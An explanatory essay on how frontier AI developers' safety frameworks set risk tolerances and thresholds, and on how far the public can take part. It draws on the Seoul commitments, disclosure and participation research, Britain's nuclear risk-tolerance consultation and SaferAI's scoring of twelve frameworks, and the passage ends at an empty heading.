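# Transparency and Public Participation in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

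## What a frontier AI framework decides, and who decides it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Most of the companies that build these models publish a frontier AI safety framework, or framework for short, in which they state which severe dangers they watch for, how they test for them, and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework.

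The decisions in a framework affect people who have no part in making them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests that companies publish the levels of risk they accept and consult outsiders when setting them. The reason it gives is that these levels often concern externalities, meaning costs and benefits that fall on society rather than the developer, and that the harms might affect some groups more than others.

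Participation means any arrangement that lets outsiders influence a decision. The weakest form is consultation, in which a company asks for views but still makes the decision alone. In stronger forms, outsiders share the decision or make it themselves. Five questions help distinguish a serious arrangement from a token one: who takes part, at what stage they take part, which decision they can influence, what power they have, and how the decision-makers respond to their input.

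### How a framework works, step by step

A company starts its framework by choosing which harms to cover. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found three harms on most lists: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research itself. Only Cohere and Nvidia listed unlawful discrimination. The lists therefore give much more weight to model risk (danger from what a model can do) than to deployment risk (danger from how and where people use it). A company could defend that choice by arguing that the harms it lists are more severe, but someone who expects a biased system to deny them a loan might choose differently.

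A framework sets a **risk tolerance**, the greatest risk of harm, in likelihood and severity, that a developer will accept. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a risk as severe if it involves a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI gives no such figure for likelihood and promises only to keep the remaining risk within "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar standard, and the company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It may consider whether a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, in which case releasing its own model adds less risk.

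**Defining capability thresholds.** Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so companies use a model's abilities as a stand-in. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the damage could be catastrophic. The UK government had suggested thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, but two careful people could easily disagree about what counts as helping "significantly".

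**Testing the model.** Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. It sets an alert level below each threshold to leave a margin, and repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier conclusion. It may release a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment. OpenAI treats a test score as a lower bound, because users with better tools or prompts may get more out of a model than its testers did. It makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on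 a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

Developers apply two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model and remove its protections. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model. They include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who is asking, and red-teaming, in which testers try to break the protections before an attacker does.

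**Deciding on release.** The company then compares the remaining risk with its tolerance and decides whether to release the model, add protections or hold it back. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

All twelve companies say they will update their frameworks. Google DeepMind reviews its own at least once a year. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, including a full rewrite in February 2026.

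### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

The British government was then preparing the first AI Safety Summit, for 1 and 2 November 2023, and asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. Its *Emerging processes* paper, from 27 October, accompanied those policies and listed nine optional practices. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the first version of the company's framework to 17 May 2024.

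Four days later, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

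Two of the eight numbered commitments matter most to outsiders. In the seventh, the companies promised public transparency about how they carry out the rest, except where openness would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself whether these exceptions apply. It should still give fuller information to "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". The signatories did not settle which details should go to whom, or when. Belfield (2025) addresses that question in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* In the eighth, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and in judging the framework, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying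 so.

A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. A ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka may be responsible for millions of users, but the commitments give it no special claim to be heard on thresholds or to receive confidential information. It could gain access only if a company chose to treat it as a trusted actor.

The commitments were voluntary, and companies had already been slow to keep an earlier promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to test their models before release, which all four had agreed to do at the British summit.

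Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At that point, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Ten of the original sixteen had therefore done what they promised, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and other scoring exercises have found that they did so to very different standards.

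The leading companies changed their safety frameworks again in 2026. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 in April. Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July, and it was still current on 2 December. OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union.

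### Who decides now, and where outsiders could come in

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it". Under the frameworks of the three leading developers, the developers themselves make nearly all of those choices.

Anthropic's staff draft a risk report, a periodic document in which the company assesses its current models and defends its decisions, and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees help choose the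 board. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway. The Trust can also demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Its account of governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name an office. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the company "may" seek outside experts' views. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

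Decisions to hold a model back follow the same pattern. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Many outsiders may welcome the pause, but they had no more formal say in it than in the earlier releases.

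The table shows what each degree of involvement could look like at each step. Companies or governments already practise some of these possibilities in part. A citizens' assembly (second row) is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, whose members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

| Step | Inform outsiders | Consult them | Give them power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Publish the list, with reasons for leaving harms out | Ask communities which harms they already see | A regulator sets a minimum list |
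| Set a risk tolerance | Publish the likelihood and severity accepted | Put the trade-off to a citizens' assembly | A legislature or regulator sets the limit |
| Define thresholds | Publish them and explain the choice | Invite comments on a draft | An outside body approves them |
| Test the model | Publish methods and results | Ask outside experts, in many languages, to propose tests | A public institute runs its own tests |
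| Apply safeguards | Describe them without helping attackers | Ask users where they fail | Reviewers can require stronger ones |
| Decide on release | Publish the risk report first | Take comments before deciding | An outside body can delay or refuse release |
| Revise the document | Publish each version with changes marked | Hold a comment period | Changes need outside consent |

The steps call for different kinds of knowledge. Few people can judge a test of a model's skill in virology, and publishing the full test could help an attacker. Setting a risk tolerance means making a value judgment, such as how large a chance of mass death is worth accepting for faster medical research, and a company's engineers have no special authority on that. The case for wide participation is strongest here, but this is also the step where companies have published the least that an outsider could argue with.

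Some developers say that outsiders should have more power. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Both proposals would move power to governments or expert bodies. Whether the wider public gained any influence would depend on how those bodies chose their members and whom they answered to.

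### Frameworks and behaviour documents

Companies also publish behaviour documents, which are easy to confuse with frameworks. A framework contains rules for the company, while a behaviour document states how a model should act, including which requests it should refuse, how it should handle a contested political question, and whose instructions come first. OpenAI's behaviour document is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution. The two kinds of document overlap in places. For instance, Anthropic plans to search its development records for training that departs from its constitution.

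AI companies that have consulted the public have mostly asked how models should behave. That is understandable, since anyone who has used a chatbot can say whether an answer seemed fair, while much of the evidence behind a framework is technical or secret. But a person who helps to decide how a model should discuss religion has had no say in how much risk of a biological attack its developer will tolerate, and a company's record of consulting the public about behaviour is poor evidence of whether it consults them about risk.

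### Affected communities and the global South

Affected communities are people who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it or live where its developers built it. They include job applicants whom employers screen with AI and patients whose clinics rely on it. People disagree about how broadly to define the term and about who may speak for such groups. Catastrophic risks make this harder because an event such as a pandemic could reach everyone. In one sense the affected community is then all of humanity, but a definition that wide does not help decide whom to invite. Unequal exposure is a more useful guide, because the same outbreak would do more harm in a country with few hospitals.

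The global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and the Pacific, which people commonly see as poorer and less influential in technology. The term isn't strictly geographic, since it includes India, which lies north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which lies south of it. Some authors prefer "Global Majority" because most of the world's people live in these countries. Others object to any single label for countries as different as Chad and Chile.

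The list of Seoul signatories partly supports that objection. The global South, if defined broadly, already has frontier developers: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI are Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in the United Arab Emirates. But none of the twenty companies has its headquarters in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

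## Theories of what transparency and participation require

Someone who lives far from a frontier AI developer could influence its decisions by acting on what the company publishes or by taking part when it decides. Researchers studied both long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, mostly in American banks, factories and city halls. Much of what they found is discouraging.

### When disclosure changes what companies do

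Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen policies that make organisations publish specific facts, such as the nutrients in a packaged food or the toxic chemicals a factory releases. In their account, disclosure works through a cycle. A company publishes information, and people who read it change what they buy, where they invest or whom they put pressure on. The company notices, works out why and changes its conduct. The policy succeeds only if that change is one policymakers wanted.

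Disclosure can fail at any stage. Readers must value the information, understand it, and have it when and where they make their choice. Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window since 1998, so diners see it at the door. American employers have had to display data sheets on hazardous chemicals since 1983, but one study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Even workers who understand the danger may have no other job to go to. Companies can also cheat, and some factories seem to have cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it.

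The researchers had enough evidence to judge the results of eight of the American policies. They rated three as highly effective (corporate financial reporting, the restaurant grades, and reports on mortgage lending), three as moderately effective, and two as ineffective. One of the ineffective policies requires large companies to give sixty days' notice of plant closures, but by then the companies have already decided to close them. The reasons policies succeeded or failed matter more than the exact ranking, which rests on studies of uneven quality. Financial reporting was rated highly effective even though Enron hid huge losses while subject to it.

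Mortgage disclosure is the most useful case for AI. American banks must report the race, gender and income of the people who receive their home loans. Community groups used this data to press banks for fairer lending, and they had leverage because federal regulators consider how well a bank serves its community before letting it merge with another. By contrast, most residents ignored reports on toxic pollution, but regulators used them, and companies with national reputations promised large cuts in pollution.

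Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure suits a problem only under certain conditions, and frontier AI fails to meet several of them. One condition is that people agree on how to measure improvement, which they do not for catastrophic risk. Another is that readers can use the information to make better choices. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, but chatbot users who switch to a rival product after reading an alarming risk report are just as exposed to an engineered pandemic. A third condition is that it is tolerable for some people to end up safer than others. American legislators banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it because they would not leave children in some communities more exposed to lead. A catastrophe caused by one careless developer would also affect the customers of careful developers, so the same reasoning favours a common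 standard for AI, with disclosure as a means of enforcing it.

Few members of the public need to read the safety frameworks themselves. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) suggest in *Transparency Policies* that private and public groups could interpret the data for them and push for better data. A newspaper or ministry in Dhaka could do this for frontier AI, although weak institutions can make even good information less effective.

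### Seeing a system does not give control over it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise an assumption behind many calls to open up algorithms, that people who can see inside a system will understand it and therefore be able to govern it. They list ten ways in which this goes wrong. Exposing an organisation achieves little if nobody can punish it, and their example is the trade in personal data. An organisation can release so many records that nobody finds the damaging one. Openness can also harm vulnerable people, and companies have their own arguments for secrecy.

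Some of their points are about the technology itself. An outsider who inspects a system sees it at one moment, and its owner may change it the next week. Even its builders may not understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the fault was.

Ananny and Crawford argue that investigators should look across a system, at the people, institutions, data and code that together produce its effects. This is good advice for investigating a frontier developer, because a full copy of a model's weights would not show an outsider whether the chief executive listens to the safety team, or how much a rival's launch date influenced a release.

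Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often disclosure fails. They also accept that access to code may sometimes be necessary, so they give no reason to stop asking for documents. *Transparent to whom?*, an article on the same problem, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. METR and the researchers who score frameworks are part of that audience, but they have no equivalent of the merger rule that gave American community groups their leverage.

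### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as "a categorical term for citizen power". Its examples come from American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, in which federal rules required officials to involve residents. It ranks what the officials did on a ladder of eight rungs.

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, don't count as participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on committees that approve whatever they are shown. In therapy, officials treat residents' poverty as a personal failing to correct. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism. Residents hear about a plan, give their opinions or sit on an advisory board, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs, citizens have real power. In a partnership, they negotiate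 with officials. Under delegated power, they hold most of the decision-making seats or full authority over a programme, and under citizen control they run it.

Arnstein's examples show how consultation can go wrong even when many people attend. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials wrote a proposal and then asked 300 residents to vote by show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic. Surveys elsewhere found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was possible. An AI company that asks people which tone of voice they prefer in a chatbot could make the same mistake.

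Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since she thought that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc and that the real world might have 150 rungs. One of her own cases also suggests that higher rungs are not always better. Planners in Denver assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, but it changed the plan because the officials chose to listen, which the residents could not have made them do.

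### Unpaid work and good publicity

Arnstein reproduced a 1968 French student poster that conjugates "participate" through I, you, he and we, and ends with "they profit". She also quoted a woman who was tired of surveys because the surveyor earned $3 an hour while the woman's washing went undone. Critics of AI companies have taken up both complaints.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns of "participation-washing" and sorts participation into work, consultation and justice. People may do work for a system without knowing it, for example when a company trains a model on their data without consent or payment. Consultation may amount to a single focus group. Participation as justice means a long relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps decide how to build a model and whether to build it at all. The paper argues that participation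 is in basic conflict with the industry's methods, since good participation depends on local circumstances and companies want products that work everywhere.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) of co-optation, in which an organisation uses people's involvement for its own ends. They advise asking who mainly benefits. A company that consults a thousand people may gain a better product, good publicity and a defence against regulation, while the participants gain little beyond the conversation itself.

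Fair pay for participants and influence over decisions are separate demands, and a company can meet either without the other. It is unfair to ask a community group in Lagos to spend a week testing a model for nothing. But if the company pays the group and ignores its findings, the group has done a job without influencing a decision.

### Who should have a say, and over what

Arnstein wrote about neighbourhoods, where it was fairly clear whose homes a city planned to demolish. Under the more general **all-affected principle** from political philosophy, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is appealing when a company in California imposes a risk on people in Ghana who never agreed to it and whose votes cannot constrain the company.

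Who is affected by a decision depends on what the decision-makers choose, so nobody can draw up a final list of participants until the decision is made. One could include everyone whom any available option might affect, but for a frontier model this means nearly everyone alive and many people not yet born. Some philosophers would include only people whom a decision binds, as a law binds citizens. That would leave out most of the people at risk from AI, because a company's decision to release a model does not bind them.

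A more promising solution is to give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. Someone has to measure the stakes, and people will dispute the measurements. The principle is best read as a standard for who has a claim to be heard. Organisers still need a method, such as elections or selection by lot, to decide who takes part.

General-purpose models make participation harder. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh et al., 2024) argues that these models lack the context of any particular use and that their makers are not accountable to any one community. Nurses who help design a triage tool for their own clinic know the patients and can complain to the manager. They have no such influence over the developer of the underlying model, which also serves banks, schools and armies with conflicting demands. Communities therefore have a better chance of influencing deployment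 risk than model risk, but frameworks deal mostly with model risk.

Companies can claim to be "democratising" AI without giving anyone a say in how it is governed. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, and sharing control over its governance. These goals can conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, many more people can use and adapt it, but no public body can recall it. Seger and colleagues prioritise governance because people need a way to settle such conflicts.

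Researchers are often vague about what they mean by "democratisation". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on machine learning and language technology that used the term. Three-quarters of them gave no goal for democratisation, and 59 percent did not explain how it would come about. The most common goals were wider access and use. If democratisation means only that, a free chatbot in Hindi democratises AI even if nobody in India can influence how much risk its developer accepts.

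### Five questions

These arguments show why each of the five questions about participation matters.

No arrangement can include everyone affected, so organisers should say whom they chose and whom they left out. The stage at which people take part also matters. The residents of New Haven were shown a proposal that was already finished, and American workers hear about a plant closure after the decision has been made. Timing matters even more if critics are right that deliberation is too slow for AI.

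How meaningful participation is depends on which decision people can influence and how much power they have over it. People can have complete control over something trivial, and a choice among options that a company has picked may leave out the one they would have preferred. Arnstein's ladder addresses power directly, treating it as a matter of degree. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) does the same and proposes "Democracy Levels", so that an organisation can set milestones and outsiders can check its progress.

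The last question is how companies respond to participants. In the cycle that Fung and colleagues describe, nothing improves until the company responds. *Participatory AI* (2025) likewise sets the aim of making AI "answerable to the communities it shapes". A company that replies to objections in writing may still reject them all, but it has to give reasons that others can challenge.

Forms of public participation can't be ranked on a single scale. A perfectly representative assembly with no power may achieve less than a small, unrepresentative committee with a veto, but which is better depends on how the committee uses its veto.

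### A worked example: tolerable risk from nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator once set out figures for the risk of death that the public should have to bear, and asked for comments. The idea came from a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, which held hearings from January 1983 to March 1985. In the inquiry's report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, Layfield (1987) wrote that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion.

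The Health and Safety Executive published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) on 4 February 1988. The government had already approved Sizewell B by then, according to Hansard (1988), the record of debates in Parliament. The regulator allowed three months for comments, and twenty-four organisations and individuals sent them (Hansard, 1988). In July, the commission that oversaw the regulator agreed that the proposed risk levels were tolerable for the planned reactors as long as strict regulation continued. It later published all the comments. A second inquiry, led by the barrister Michael Barnes, then examined the document while considering a new station at Hinkley Point. The regulator issued a revised version in 1992.

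This document calls a risk "tolerable" if people live with it for the sake of some benefit while expecting those in charge to keep reducing it, and "acceptable" if they would take it more or less as it is. The regulator started from a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, it would not ask for improvements that cost money. Between those two levels, a company had to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Just under the public limit, this meant spending money until the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk.

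The last column of the table is simple multiplication, to show what the levels mean.

| Yearly risk of death | Use in the 1992 version | Comparable risk | Deaths a year if a million people faced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | Work in high-risk groups in industries such as mining | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for the public, any large plant | Traffic accidents | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public, new nuclear stations | Accidents at work in the safest industries | 10 |
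| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home | 1 |

The third row was new in 1992. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. The Health and Safety Executive kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it thought they could broadly achieve it. Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. The Executive refused to make this a standard, because the average depends on which workers are counted.

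Judged by the five questions, this was a mixed success. The public could comment on how much risk to tolerate, which was the central decision, but only two dozen did, too late to affect Sizewell B and with no power beyond persuasion. The regulator responded unusually well, publishing the comments and explaining which of Barnes's figures it accepted and why. It credited the tighter benchmark to Barnes and mentioned the written comments only in general terms, so there is no sign that an ordinary commenter changed a figure. Barnes was reviewing an application that the industry wanted approved, much as American community groups had their best chance when a bank wanted to merge. A comment period attached to a pending decision may therefore achieve more than a general invitation to comment, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

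### What carries over to AI

The nuclear numbers would be misleading if a company simply copied them. They limit the risk to one person from one plant, and those most at risk live nearby, whereas the risk from a frontier model is not confined to one area. If each of the world's roughly eight billion people faced a risk of 1 in a million a year, which the regulator called broadly acceptable, about 8,000 people would die each year. A limit on individual risk also does not distinguish 8,000 separate deaths from one disaster that kills 8,000 people. Because individual risk was not enough, the regulator considered large accidents separately as "societal risk", which includes disruption, fear and people's special aversion to many deaths at once. A tolerance for catastrophic AI risk would need to be a limit on societal risk.

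A deeper problem is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Engineers could estimate the risk from a reactor by combining recorded failure rates for its parts and working out what would happen if several safety systems failed together. They had much less data on operators who misunderstood what the plant was doing, as happened at Three Mile Island in the United States. The regulator made a rough judgment that human error and similar factors would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. In AI, most of the risk comes from sources with little data, because attackers adapt, new models behave differently from old ones, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. If a company announced a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, that figure would be a guess, even though it looked like a measurement.

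The regulator's approach is still useful where its calculations fail. The regulator was willing to judge which of two designs was safer even when it could not say how often either would fail, and it noted that a benchmark may be a written standard instead of a number. An AI developer could state the worst outcome it is prepared to risk, how strong the evidence for its safeguards must be, and what finding would make it stop. It could also promise that each new model will add no more risk than the last. People outside the company could debate all of this in ordinary language.

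The regulator's authority is harder to reproduce. The regulator could refuse a nuclear station a licence or keep a reactor shut after an inspection. Under their frameworks, the leading AI developers mostly judge their own compliance.

### Is catastrophic risk a matter for experts?

According to the Health and Safety Executive, people tended to regard industrial risk as a subject for experts before Layfield's report. Many experts opposed discussing it with the public because they thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public to grasp. Others said that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussion just provoked objections.

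The objection is at least as strong for AI, where the tests are highly technical. Fung and colleagues also note that most people overestimate rare disasters and underestimate everyday hazards. A public vote would be a worthless way to estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic.

The regulator replied that whether a risk is tolerable is a different question from how large it is. A dam endangers the people nearby for the benefit of others further away. Engineers can estimate the chance that it will fail, but engineering cannot determine whether the exchange is fair. People may also reasonably dread one kind of death more than another. The regulator concluded that such judgements were "not matters for experts alone" and belonged to the people bearing the risks, who are entitled to the best technical advice.

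The public should decide how much risk is tolerable, but uncertainty makes it harder to leave the rest to experts. Suppose that a citizens' assembly sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, and that competent experts can defend any estimate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. The experts, or the company that chooses among them, will then decide whether the model passes, and the assembly's limit will have almost no effect. The public would therefore also need a say in how sure a developer must be before it releases a model, and in what it should do when experts disagree. Lay people can make these judgements about caution and fairness after hearing the evidence, while technical tasks such as designing a virology test should stay with specialists.

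Outsiders sometimes know facts that experts lack, as the planners in Denver discovered. A health worker in rural Bangladesh may not understand how a model could help someone make a pathogen, but she knows how long an outbreak could spread before anyone reported it, which affects how severe the harm would be.

The British solution also relied on a single country's institutions. The regulator expected people to settle the question through public discussion, their representatives and the courts, and Parliament could overrule the regulator. No legislature both has authority over a developer in San Francisco and represents its users in Nairobi.

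## Scoring the published frameworks

Several research groups now score the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. Fung and colleagues thought private groups could do this kind of interpreting for the public. A few of the scoring criteria concern what companies promise to outsiders.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is probably the most detailed scoring. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. This material runs to more than 100,000 words and lets a company or a sceptical reader look up any judgement and dispute it.

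The researchers took their criteria from industries with a long history of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting a risk tolerance), treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Within each part, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important. A company scores 0 percent on a criterion if its framework does not mention it, 50 percent if the framework covers it reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100 percent only if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

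Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. The other seven companies scored 18 percent or less, with Cohere lowest at 8. The median across all the companies was 18 percent.

These numbers look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. Comparing the companies with each other is more revealing. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of what a typical framework lacks already exists in a competitor's. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 percent and such a company would score 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is the easiest part to borrow from other industries, since banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors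 for decades. Setting a tolerable level of risk for AI is harder, because nobody has yet worked out a good way to calculate it.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) got the top score. The other companies may write better policies. They may also find it easier to make promises because their models are weaker and they will never have to act on them.

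### What the companies promise outsiders

One criterion concerns consultation about risk tolerance. To earn full marks, a company would need a structured process for asking the public how much risk to accept, and would have to state when it must get input from regulators. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0 percent. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for saying that it draws on "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums". Even that score seems generous, since neither involves the public or a regulator.

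Full marks for consultation would add only about 0.9 points out of 100 to a company's overall score. The criterion makes up half of a subscore for how a company sets its risk tolerance, and that subscore makes up 20 percent of the risk-tolerance score, so full marks would add 10 points to the risk-tolerance score. Google DeepMind's 10 percent on the criterion adds one point, about a quarter of its risk-tolerance score of 4 percent. Risk tolerance makes up 35 percent of the analysis part, which makes up a quarter of the total, so the 10 points are multiplied by 0.35 × 0.25 in the overall score. A company would gain more by committing to test its models on a fixed schedule, which is worth up to 1.25 points.

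The same multiplication gives the middle column of this table, which lists the main criteria that concern people outside the company.

| Criterion | Most it can add to the overall score, in points out of 100 | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| Seek public or regulator input into the risk tolerance | 0.9 | Google DeepMind 10%, the rest 0% |
| Justify any departure from the risk tolerances of other industries | 0.9 | All 0% |
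| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0.2 | All 0% |
| Let third parties vet the methods for testing models | 0.8 | 0% to 25% |
| Let third parties repeat the tests | 0.8 | 0% to 50% |
| Share test results with the public, governments and others | 1.1 | 0% to 90% |
| Share information with industry peers and governments | 0.4 | 0% to 90% |
| Use external auditors | 2.5 | 0% to 90% |

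Every framework scored zero on interference, the criterion that covers whether a company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. Without that promise, a company could ask an evaluator to soften a finding, or stop the evaluator from publishing it, and still comply with its framework. Stelling and colleagues do not accuse any company of doing so. Anthropic would probably score above zero today, since its current policy lets reviewers publish their disagreements.

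Companies differ much more on whether they will share test results. The score for transparency about evaluations combines this with the promise not to interfere, and ranged from 0 to 77 percent. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to giving summaries to the public and its staff, and to informing the government, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64, Google DeepMind 43, and Magic and Naver 0. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a material risk to public safety, and did not commit to publishing results.

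Even a high score can reflect a modest promise. Anthropic earned 75 percent on external auditing for a roughly annual third-party review, but it limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic had written the reports its policy required, but not whether their conclusions were right. G42 and Anthropic each earned 90 percent for sharing information with peers and governments. G42 promised fuller details to its home government, and Anthropic promised to notify the American government if a model needed stronger protection. Anthropic also mentioned AI safety institutes and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Neither company made a specific promise to the governments of countries that only use its models.

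The researchers found little for the public to debate on risk tolerance, because no company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be to be unacceptable. The British nuclear regulator, by contrast, had given people a number they could object to. Meta did best at describing its tolerance in words, scoring 75 percent for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent. One of these is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, and a person without technical training could easily have a view on whether that belongs on the list.

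A hypothetical company that copied the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still score only 10 percent on consultation and 0 percent on interference. On most criteria, a weak framework could improve by copying a stronger one, but the twelve frameworks contained little or nothing to copy for these two promises.

### How far to trust the scores

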